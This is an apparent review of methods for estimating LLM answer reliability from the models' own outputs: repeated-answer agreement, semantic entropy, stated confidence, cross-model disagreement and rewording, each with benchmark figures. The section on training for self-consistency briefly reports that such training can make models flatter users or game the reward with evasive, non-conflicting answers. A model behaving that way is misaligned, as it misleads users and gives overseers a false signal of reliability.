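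The formula leaves out the probability that the new answer is neutral, so it can treat an omission as substantial disagreement. If the new answer doesn't mention the matter at all, and the classifier gives 0.90 to neutral, 0.06 to contradiction and 0.04 to entailment, the ratio is 0.06 ÷ 0.10 = 0.6.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) assesses a single claim by sorting 25 new answers into those that entail it, contradict it or do neither, then computing the entropy of the three shares. A weakness of this measure is that the entropy is 0 both when all 25 answers contradict the claim and when all 25 entail it. SelfCheckGPT would give a score near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second.

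Farquhar and colleagues extract the claims from a model's answer, have a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and ask the original model each question three more times. The claim's score is the average semantic entropy over its questions. They use questions rather than regenerating sentences because one version of a sentence might describe a person's family and the next the person's profession, even when there is no uncertainty about the facts. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this score separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

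### Answers the model never gave

Repeated answers are only a sample of what the model might say. If a model gives a certain answer 10% of the time, five repetitions have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing it, and ten have a 35% chance. Entropy computed from the sample assigns zero probability to the missing answers.

In *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda (2025) calculate the missing probability from token probabilities. In their example, the question is where St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel are, and the sampled answers are "vatican" and "vatican city". The model starts its answer with "vatican" with probability 0.8. It then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4, and it always stops after "city".

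- "vatican": 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- "vatican city": 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- all other answers: 1 − 0.48 − 0.32 = 0.20

The calculation has to include the probability of stopping. Without it, "vatican" would get the full 0.8, which already covers "vatican city".

On 500 trivia questions with the older model Falcon-40B, the unobserved probability predicted errors about as well as the entropy of the exact word sequences. It did so even from a single answer, whereas the entropy measures depended on the number of answers. But it doesn't measure how the probability is split among answers already in the sample. If a model says "Born" half the time and "Sommerfeld" half the time, and both have appeared, the unobserved probability is 0. It also counts unseen rewordings of the same answer as missing. An outsider without token probabilities can't calculate the unobserved probability and can only reduce it by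 repeating the question more often.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

The best-known results for semantic entropy come from models that are now several generations old. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models, with ten answers per question. Its average AUROC across 30 combinations of model and task was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without regard to meaning. The version that only counts answers performed similarly to the one that uses token probabilities.

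Bouchard and Chauhan compared text-only scores for answers from GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro to six sets of questions, using 15 extra answers per question. Scores that used an entailment classifier were usually the best, but the ranking varied between sets. On one set of open questions, 28% of Gemini's answers were correct, compared with 63% of those for which the best text-only score was above 0.6.

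Arana and colleagues tested the entropy of five extracted answers per prompt on 130 prompts. AUROC was 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.64 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o made so few errors that its 95% interval was wide, from 0.51 to 0.77. AUROC was 0.68 on school mathematics, 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.96 on instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The 0.96 is weak evidence about agreement as a signal of support, because the program that extracted the answers had already checked whether each text obeyed the instruction.

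Wang and Zhang's June 2026 benchmark allows a comparison with stated confidence on the same questions. They tested 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. Three of the four datasets have open-ended questions: TriviaQA (trivia), HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and CoQA (conversations about a passage). They used the fourth, TruthfulQA, in its multiple-choice form. They took 500 questions from each dataset for evaluation and 50 more for tuning. Methods that needed repeated answers sampled five at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.1 judged the open-ended answers against a reference answer.

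For stated confidence, Wang and Zhang compared a single reply with an average over five. In the averaged version they grouped the replies by meaning, averaged the stated confidence for each group and chose the answer with the highest average. These are the mean AUROCs on the open-ended questions:

| Format of stated confidence | One reply | Averaged over five replies |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 0.70 | 0.79 |
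| Single number | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Two candidates | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Full distribution | 0.77 | 0.83 |

The agreement measures, which ignore stated confidence, all scored below the averaged versions. They beat three of the four single-reply formats and were about level with the fourth, the full distribution:

| Agreement measure | How it compares answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Graded entailment | 0.783 |
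| Degree | Graded entailment | 0.782 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | Graded entailment, with extra weight on close matches | 0.781 |
| Soft count of meanings | Graded entailment | 0.776 |
| SINdex | Groups of similar embeddings | 0.771 |
| Average embedding similarity | Embeddings | 0.765 |
| Semantic entropy | Groups by two-way entailment | 0.761 |

When a question will be asked five times anyway, it is therefore worth asking for a confidence score each time. This adds only a few words to each reply, and the averaged scores beat every agreement measure in the table. Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point, so the gain came mostly from better confidence scores rather than more accurate answers. Methods that combine several signals performed similarly.

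The averages hide a large difference between models. Averaging Wang and Zhang's results over the three open-ended sets gives these AUROCs for each model:

| Model | Single number, one reply | Full distribution, one reply | Degree, five replies | Full distribution, averaged over five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
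| GPT-5-mini | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

For GPT-5-mini, a full distribution from one reply did better than the degree measure from five, and averaging such distributions over five replies brought no gain. Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways, which would make its answers look less consistent than they are. Greater ability alone doesn't explain the pattern, because DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate on TriviaQA and nearly as accurate on HotpotQA. GPT-5-mini also got about 95% of the CoQA questions right, so the CoQA part of its average depends on only two or three dozen wrong answers.

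Averaging confidence over repeated replies can make calibration worse when a model is nearly always right, because a few inconsistent replies are enough to pull the average confidence below the true accuracy. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini's single confidence number had a calibration error of 0.01 when taken from one reply and 0.11 when averaged over five.

On the multiple-choice questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for stated confidence from one reply and 0.78 to 0.85 for the averaged versions. None of the four sets tests hard reasoning, where agreement can predict correctness little better than chance.

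### Why entailment tended to beat embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. "Max Born supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate" and "James Franck supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate" share a subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings are likely to be close. An entailment classifier can detect that the two sentences conflict. Wang and Zhang suggest that entailment did better for this reason, since whether an answer is correct often depends on one name, date or quantity.

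The advantage was only one or two hundredths of AUROC, and it didn't extend to semantic entropy, which scored below both embedding measures. Semantic entropy also uses entailment, so its lower score may be due to the hard groups. With only five answers, moving one to another group can change the entropy considerably.

The choice of classifier output also affects how well the score works. Lin and colleagues found that entailment worked better than the absence of contradiction. When they asked why the plague that struck Athens was so devastating, the ten answers included "a large flock of birds", "Soldiers returning from battle" and "because they were". Few of the answers contradict each other, so a score based on contradiction indicated low uncertainty. They don't entail each other either, so the entailment score correctly indicated high uncertainty. In their experiments, the choice between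 entailment, contradiction and word overlap made more difference than the choice of graph measure.

### The cost in model calls

Wang and Zhang's set-up uses six calls to the model to compute an agreement score, one for the answer and five for the repetitions. Bouchard and Chauhan's uses 16. With a reasoning model, the user pays for a new chain of reasoning in every call. The calls can run at the same time, so adding more raises the cost faster than the waiting time.

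*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) points out that comparing the answers adds work that grows roughly with the square of their number. Checking every pair in both directions takes 20 runs of the classifier for five answers and 90 for ten. Each run takes little compute compared with generating an answer, because the classifier can be much smaller than the model that wrote the answers. The same scores can also be used for several measures, as in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), which computes semantic entropy and the graph measures from one table of pairwise scores. Even so, Bouchard and Chauhan advise against entailment scores where users need a fast reply.

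Long answers widen the difference in how much computation the methods need. SelfCheckGPT needs five extra model calls and 150 classifier runs to check a 30-sentence biography against five new ones. If the biography contains 30 claims and each gets two questions, Farquhar and colleagues' method needs 180 extra answers, plus the calls that extract the claims and write the questions.

More repetitions generally improve the ranking. Wang and Zhang found this for agreement measures on Qwen3-4B, while averaged stated confidence fluctuated without a steady gain. When Lin and colleagues tested LLaMA on trivia questions, three answers per question were enough to clearly improve on discarding answers at random. With 20 answers per question, keeping only the half of the questions with the best degree scores raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%.

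## Repeated wrong answers, and what a second model adds

Asking a question more often gives a clearer picture of which answers a model favours, but doesn't show whether its favourite is right. The case for treating agreement as a sign of correctness has three premises:

1. If a model has learned the right answer, it gives that answer on most repetitions.
2. If it hasn't, it chooses among several plausible answers, so its wrong answers scatter.
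3. The repetitions are random enough to reveal the scatter.

If all three hold, answers that agree are more likely to be right than answers that don't. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) explain why wrong answers might differ from one another. A language model learns a probability distribution over text, so when it hasn't learned an answer, it tends to spread its probability over plausible answers.

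An example shows how much depends on the scatter. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, and all ten of its answers match on 90% of those questions. The value of a unanimous answer then depends on how often the model is unanimous when it is wrong:

share of unanimous answers that are right = (0.7 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × share of wrong cases that are unanimous)

| Share of wrong cases that are unanimous | Share of unanimous answers that are right |
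|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 45% | 82% |
| 90% | 70% |

In the last row, unanimous answers are right no more often than the model's answers in general, so agreement carries no information.

### Two models with equally firm answers

Suppose one company trains a model on texts that name Max Born as Oppenheimer's supervisor. Another company trains a model on texts that repeat the faulty reference work, which names James Franck. Each name appears so often in the training texts that the model trained on them gives it ten times out of ten.

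Both sets of answers have an agreement share of 1 and a semantic entropy of 0, so any score based only on how well a model's answers match each other will be the same for both models. Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, which is evidence of correctness only to the extent that consistent answers are more often right than wrong.

### How often models repeat an error

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this kind of error self-consistent. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted an error as self-consistent if the first answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning. At a higher temperature the answers would vary more, so fewer errors would meet this definition.

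They counted such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, self-consistent errors may therefore make up a growing share of their mistakes.

To compare how easy the two kinds are to detect, Tan and colleagues built test sets with equal numbers of each, mixed with correct answers. These are the AUROCs for semantic entropy:

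| Model | Science, inconsistent errors | Science, self-consistent errors | Trivia, inconsistent errors | Trivia, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The definition makes the low figures almost inevitable. If every wrong answer in the test has an entropy of about 0, correct answers can only have similar or higher entropy. The results for other methods are more informative, because those methods aren't part of the definition. When the researchers asked each model whether its own answer was true and read off the token probability, AUROC was 0.67 to 0.85 for inconsistent errors and 0.53 to 0.75 for self-consistent ones. Even classifiers that use the model's activations did worse on the self-consistent errors.

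### Agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined agreement on much harder questions, from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. As a course assignment, 53 people asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models questions, repeating each one 50 times at temperature 1, which produced 265,000 answers.

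Ding measured the rank correlation between the agreement share and whether the most common answer was right. Across 12 combinations of model, instructions and question set, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, with the higher values mostly on AIME. These are some of the results for GPQA:

| Model | Average agreement share | Most common answer right | Correlation | Wrong when agreement is 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
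| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason first | 0.79 | 58% | 0.38 | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 | 48% |

GPT-4.1 gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mini model. Its agreement share was at least 0.8 on 77% of its GPQA results, and nearly half of those were wrong.

The 48% figure calls for some caution because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, several generations ago, and the participants did not log which version they used. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (0.89 against 0.82) at the same accuracy, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference in correlation. Some GPQA questions also appear ambiguous or have a doubtful answer key, which would make some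 correct answers count as errors.

A model can also repeat a choice because of its letter rather than its content, which explains some of the agreement on GPQA. When Ding shuffled the options, the mini model's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. GPT-4.1 kept the same majority answer across the different orders on only 56% of the questions, and the mini model on 35%. Both chose option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

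A smaller test of newer models used 48 GPQA questions, each asked ten times. High-agreement answers were wrong 43% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Opus was the most self-consistent of the three but, again, the most self-consistent model was not the most accurate.

### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. Switching modes doesn't change a model's weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a separate ordinary one can't show what reasoning does, because the two usually also differ in training and size. Each Qwen3 model answered every question eight times in each mode.

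Althoubi measured how much the wrong answers scatter with a collision index, which is the chance that two different wrong answers picked at random from the sample are the same:

collision index = Σ n(answer) × (n(answer) − 1) ÷ [n(wrong) × (n(wrong) − 1)]

Here n(answer) is the number of times a particular wrong answer occurs, and n(wrong) is the total number of wrong answers. Suppose a model names Born three times out of eight and is wrong the other five times:

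| The five wrong answers | Collision index | Most common answer overall |
|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld five times | 20 ÷ 20 = 1 | Sommerfeld, 5 to 3 |
| Sommerfeld four times, Franck once | 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6 | Sommerfeld, 4 to 3 |
| Sommerfeld twice; Franck, Pauli and Heisenberg once each | 2 ÷ 20 = 0.1 | Born, 3 to 2 |

The model is right equally often in each row, but a majority vote finds the right answer only when the errors scatter.

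The index requires at least two wrong answers, and a model has fewer such problems with reasoning on. The 8-billion model had 25 of them on one mathematics set with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore also compared the modes on only those problems where both had made at least two errors:

| Question set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
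|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.27 | too few problems | too few problems |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

Reasoning raised the index in all nine comparisons. That consistency is the main evidence, because six of the nine differences are too uncertain to be convincing individually. A preference for certain option letters can't easily explain the result, since both modes used the same weights and the same order of options.

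Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which scatter matters, those with fewer than half the answers right, from 37% to 14% on average. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 80% to 17% on AIME, but only from 47% to 34% on GPQA. The two effects roughly cancelled out in the accuracy of majority voting.

Agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. With reasoning on, its AUROC on MATH-500 was 0.92 for the smaller model and 0.94 for the larger one. On the other four sets together, it was 0.81 and 0.83. All four figures were 0.02 to 0.06 higher with reasoning off.

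Guessing limits how well agreement can identify correct answers on multiple-choice questions. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, nothing in its output can separate a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of GPQA right, where chance is 25%. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew 18% of the answers, and about half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Althoubi calculates that no score based on its output could then exceed an AUROC of about 0.74. Agreement reached 0.61, which is weak, but less weak against that limit than against a perfect score of 1.

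### Consistency as a property of a model

A user might choose a consistent model, expecting it to make fewer mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this expectation with a different kind of consistency. They asked a model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model whether its output had that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "None of the above" becomes correct, then has to answer the new question.

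They ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and compared the results with a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for the models' scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, however, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes on that concept.

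The finding is therefore relevant to choosing between models, but it gives no reason to distrust a particular answer for being consistent. It rests on only ten models and shows an association rather than a cause. One possible explanation is that some models approve of almost anything they are shown, so they would pass many of the consistency tests and might also accept medical mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that separating this tendency from true consistency needs more work.

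### Comparing answers with another model

In the thought experiment, a user who puts the question to both models sees at once that they disagree. If a question has only one right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this into a score:

1. Ask the model under test the question several times.
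2. Ask one or more other models the same question several times.
3. Measure how similar the first model's answers are to each other.
4. Measure how similar they are to the other models' answers.

Step 3 gives the model's self-disagreement, which is the same as the degree measure's uncertainty for a question: 1 minus the average similarity. The comparison with other models adds two quantities:

cross-model disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

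gap = cross-model disagreement − self-disagreement

Hamidieh and colleagues use self-disagreement to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, and the gap between self-disagreement and cross-model disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The other models stand in for the "plausible models" in the formula for epistemic uncertainty. The two estimates add up to cross-model disagreement, so the paper's "total uncertainty" is how much the model's answers differ from the other models' answers.

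In these invented examples, similarity is 1 if two answers name the same person and 0 otherwise:

| Model under test | Other model | Self-disagreement | Cross-model disagreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sommerfeld 10 times | Born 8, Sommerfeld 2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Born 10 times | Born 8, Sommerfeld 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Born 5, Sommerfeld 5 | Born 10 times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sommerfeld 10 times | Sommerfeld 10 times | 0 | 0 | 0 |

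A score based on repetition is the same for the first two rows, but comparison with the other model separates them. The gap is not enough by itself, because it is 0 in the third row even though the model is clearly uncertain. A user who wants a score for one answer can compare just that answer with the other model's. In the third row, the cross-model disagreement would then be 0 for "Born" and 1 for "Sommerfeld".

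The researchers tested five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. To keep the amount of computation comparable, they used ten answers for each score, taking two from each of five models for cross-model disagreement and all ten from one model for self-disagreement. Cross-model disagreement had the higher average AUROC on every task. The gain was 0.15 on questions that require combining facts, 0.14 on questions about a passage and 0.13 on translation, but much smaller on school mathematics. On the difficult factual questions of SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

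The method also helped detect the errors that repetition misses. Among the 5% of cases with the least self-disagreement, the gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones. The method worked worst on summaries, because two good summaries can differ a lot.

A second model can help because it may not share the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Their method gives the question and answer to a second model and applies a classifier, trained on marked answers, to that model's activations. It therefore doesn't necessarily need activations from the model that wrote the answer. Using Llama 3.1 70B as the second model, it detected self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a classifier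 using Qwen's own activations.

### Choosing the other model, and when to ask it

The second model doesn't have to be better than the one under test. Xue and colleagues trained a neural network to extract as much as possible from the similarities among a model's own answers. The best existing agreement scores performed almost as well, which suggests that better formulas for combining these similarities would add little. Adding similarities to a second model's answers improved the network's performance. On trivia questions, this helped Llama 3 70B even when the second model was weaker. A weighted average of self-disagreement and cross-model disagreement did nearly as well as the network.

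To save money, Xue and colleagues propose consulting the second model only when self-disagreement is in a middle range. They accept the answer if self-disagreement is low and reject it if it is high. Hamidieh and colleagues object that this skips the cases in which a second model is most useful. The model that always names Franck has no self-disagreement, so the procedure would accept its answer without consulting the second model. A user who mainly fears confident errors would do better to use the second model when the first model's answers agree with each other.

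Hamidieh's team tried several ways of choosing the other models. Hamidieh says in MIT EECS's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that the simplest, taking models from different companies, worked best. This approach assumes that different companies' models make different mistakes.

### When models share errors

Disagreement between two models proves that at least one is wrong, but agreement has no such force, because both may have learned the same falsehood. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

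shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.25, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for text answers, both accept 2.1%, about four times as many. If the first model makes every error that the second does, both accept 5%.

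The tests covered 15 open-weight models and five datasets. In the worst case, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The comparison of families used classifiers that read activations, so the figures for text answers may differ. A different family may help less than expected because a lower correlation reduces only one of the formula's two terms, while lower error rates reduce both. An accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than one picked only because it comes from a different family.

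A user without an answer key can still prove that two models share some errors. The user asks each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. If this happens with 6 of 100 pairs, both models accept at least 6% of the false claims. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, as two models would if they had firmly learned the same falsehood.

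Different models often choose the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on four-option questions, they do this much more often than the one-third of the time expected by chance, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors may explain some of that difference, but weaker models in the vote could also account for part of it.

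Ding compared GPT-4.1 with the three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Because models favour some letters over others, Ding estimated the chance rate by shuffling each model's actual wrong answers among the questions:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Questions both got wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 67% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 71% | 38% |
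| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 50% | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and faulty answer keys could explain some of these cases.

These rates are compatible with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because they cover different sets of questions. Ding considers only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues also include those that the second model got right. Multiple-choice questions also have few wrong options, so two wrong answers are more likely to match. A second model can therefore expose many of the first model's errors even if the two often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

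Shared errors matter most where the task calls for interpretation. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, asked GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 to classify why school pupils had gone wrong in 100 passages from mathematics tutoring. The options included a slip in calculation, a gap in understanding and too little information to tell. Two people had classified the same passages and settled their differences without seeing the models' labels. Cohn and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

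| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| One model with another | 0.755 to 0.781 |
| One model with the final human labels | 0.524 to 0.597 |
| Majority of the three models with the final human labels | 0.568 |
| The two people before discussion | 0.588 |

The models agreed with each other much more than with the human labels, and taking their majority vote didn't help. They shared a tendency to diagnose a gap in understanding. In one passage, the recording cut off before the pupil finished, so the people made no diagnosis, but all three models diagnosed a gap. The human labels are an imperfect standard, since the two people initially disagreed on 29 passages. Even so, a user who saw only the agreement among models would have had no sign of this tendency.

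### If developers train models to be consistent

The evidence so far comes from models whose developers did not necessarily aim for consistency. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue that they should. Their proposal adds a reward for consistency to the usual training objective:

new objective = usual objective + λ × consistency across related answers

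The number λ sets how much consistency counts. The reward could, for example, favour a model that gives the same answer whatever opinion the user has expressed. Pres and colleagues warn that a model could earn this reward without becoming more useful, perhaps by giving answers so cautious that they never conflict. They therefore recommend combining the reward with training that rewards helpful answers or matches reference data. They also cite work in which consistency training made models more likely to flatter users.

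Such training could make agreement less useful as evidence. Suppose a model names Born in six of ten answers to one question, and gives the same wrong answer in six of ten to another. If training rewards matching answers, whether or not they are right, the model may start giving each of these answers ten times out of ten. Its most common answers would be no more accurate than before, but users would no longer see the varied answers that were a sign of a problem with the second question. In the opening example, this would move the model from the first row of the table towards the last.

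The proposal by Pres and colleagues also counts a model as consistent when its stated confidence matches how often its repeated answers are right. Training for this requires an answer key, so the model can't succeed merely by repeating itself. Stated confidence could then become more informative while agreement became less so. Users can't see how a provider trained its latest model, so anyone who relies on agreement should recheck after each update how often unanimous answers are wrong.

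## Stability when the question or its context changes

A model that gives the same answer ten times to one wording of a question may give a different answer to another wording. Evaluators can therefore change the question or its context as well as repeating it. How to interpret the result depends on whether the change gives the model a good reason to revise its answer.

| Change | Example | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
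|---|---|---|---|
| The same question in another form | New wording, or options in a new order | The answer depended on the form, so its support is weak | The answer passes, but a firmly learned error would pass too |
| A decisive new fact | A university record that names someone else | The model used the record, or just copied the name in it | The model missed or rejected strong evidence |
| Disagreement without evidence | "I think that's wrong." | The model gave way to pressure, and the answer may still have been right | The model resisted pressure, as it may do for every answer |

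### A score from rewordings

*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores the effect of rewording a question. In one example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z would reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It wrongly answered "No" and gave that answer a probability of 92%, although Jay-Z is older. Repeating the question would mostly have produced the same error, but four rewordings produced two "Yes" answers and two "No" answers, for a score of 0.50.

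The method has four steps:

1. Ask a language model to reword the question in several ways.
2. Put the original question and each rewording to the model under test.
3. Measure how similar each new answer is to the original answer.
4. Average these similarities, giving more weight to rewordings that are closer to the original question.

score = Σ (similarity of answers × similarity of questions) ÷ Σ similarity of questions

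Suppose a model answers "Max Born" to "Who supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate?" and is then asked three rewordings of the question. The table compares two ways of setting the weights. The first measures word overlap as twice the length of the longest sequence of words that both questions contain in the same order, divided by the total number of words in the two questions. The second uses invented values for a measure that captures meaning well.

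| Rewording | Answer | Similarity of answers | Weight from shared words | Weight from meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the supervisor of Oppenheimer's doctorate? | Max Born | 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Which professor supervised Oppenheimer's doctorate? | Max Born | 1 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Who examined Oppenheimer's doctorate? | James Franck | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |

Without weights, the score is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. The weights based on meaning raise it to 1.90 ÷ 2.20 = 0.86, but the weights based on shared words lower it to 1.22 ÷ 1.97 = 0.62.

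### When a rewording asks something else

All three answers in the table are correct. Franck did examine Oppenheimer, so the low score is a false alarm caused by a rewording that changed the question's meaning. Gao and colleagues added the weights to limit the effect of such rewordings, but changing one word can alter the meaning while leaving most of the words in place, and word overlap then gives the bad rewording the most weight. Word overlap was still the best of the three similarity measures they tried.

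Their own Jay-Z example contains a milder case. Two of the rewordings begin "Is it likely that" and "Is it possible that", although the original asks what will happen. An event can be possible without happening, so "Yes" to one question and "No" to the other can both be right. A rewording can also hide a problem by revealing the answer, for example by mentioning that the supervisor later shared the 1954 Nobel Prize in Physics.

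An outsider can reduce these errors by reading the rewordings before using them, or by making changes that don't alter the question, such as adding a blank line or changing the general instructions. But these safer changes may be less informative. Gao and colleagues found that rewording gave better calibration than extra characters or new instructions in more than half of their tests.

Across five models, including GPT-4 and PaLM 2, and four question sets, their method cut calibration error by about half on average. Part of that gain came from a higher temperature, which they often combined with rewording. The improvement levelled off at about five rewordings.

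The advantage is less clear on newer models. Wang and Zhang compared SPUQ, using the original question and four rewordings, with methods that asked the original question five times. SPUQ's average AUROC on open-ended questions was 0.776, compared with 0.782 for the degree measure. SPUQ did slightly better on trivia (0.80 against 0.78) and worse on conversations about a passage (0.73 against 0.76). Rewording a question from a conversation can easily make it unclear whom "she" refers to, which may explain the lower score. A later method, Inverse-Entropy, also compares the rewordings with each other, but its average was 0.756.

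### Stable accuracy, unstable answers

A model's overall accuracy can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this prompt multiplicity and measure it in two ways:

- Ambiguity is the share of questions for which at least two versions of the prompt produce different answers.
- Self-consistency is the chance that two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produce the same answer to a particular question.

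An answer counts as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. If nine of ten versions of a question lead to one option and the tenth leads to another, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The answer is stable, but the question still adds to the ambiguity because one version changed the answer. Ambiguity can therefore make a model look more erratic than it is, and adding more versions can raise ambiguity but never lower it.

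The study covered eight question sets and 16 open-weight models with about 3 to 30 billion parameters. On Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, the researchers changed only the order of the options. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, they changed the order of the worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Med-HALT accuracy | Med-HALT ambiguity | TruthfulQA ambiguity |
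|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 35% | 61% | 22% |
| Bloom 7.1B | 29% | 56% | 18% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 29% | 52% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 35% | 31% | 17% |

Accuracy on Med-HALT typically varied by less than one percentage point between versions. The two Llama models were about equally accurate, but the older one changed its answer on almost twice as many questions. Reordering options rarely changes what a question means, so poor rewording can't explain the Med-HALT figures. It may explain part of the roughly 40% ambiguity on a third set, Wiki-FACTOR, where a program reworded the text and nobody checked whether its meaning had changed.

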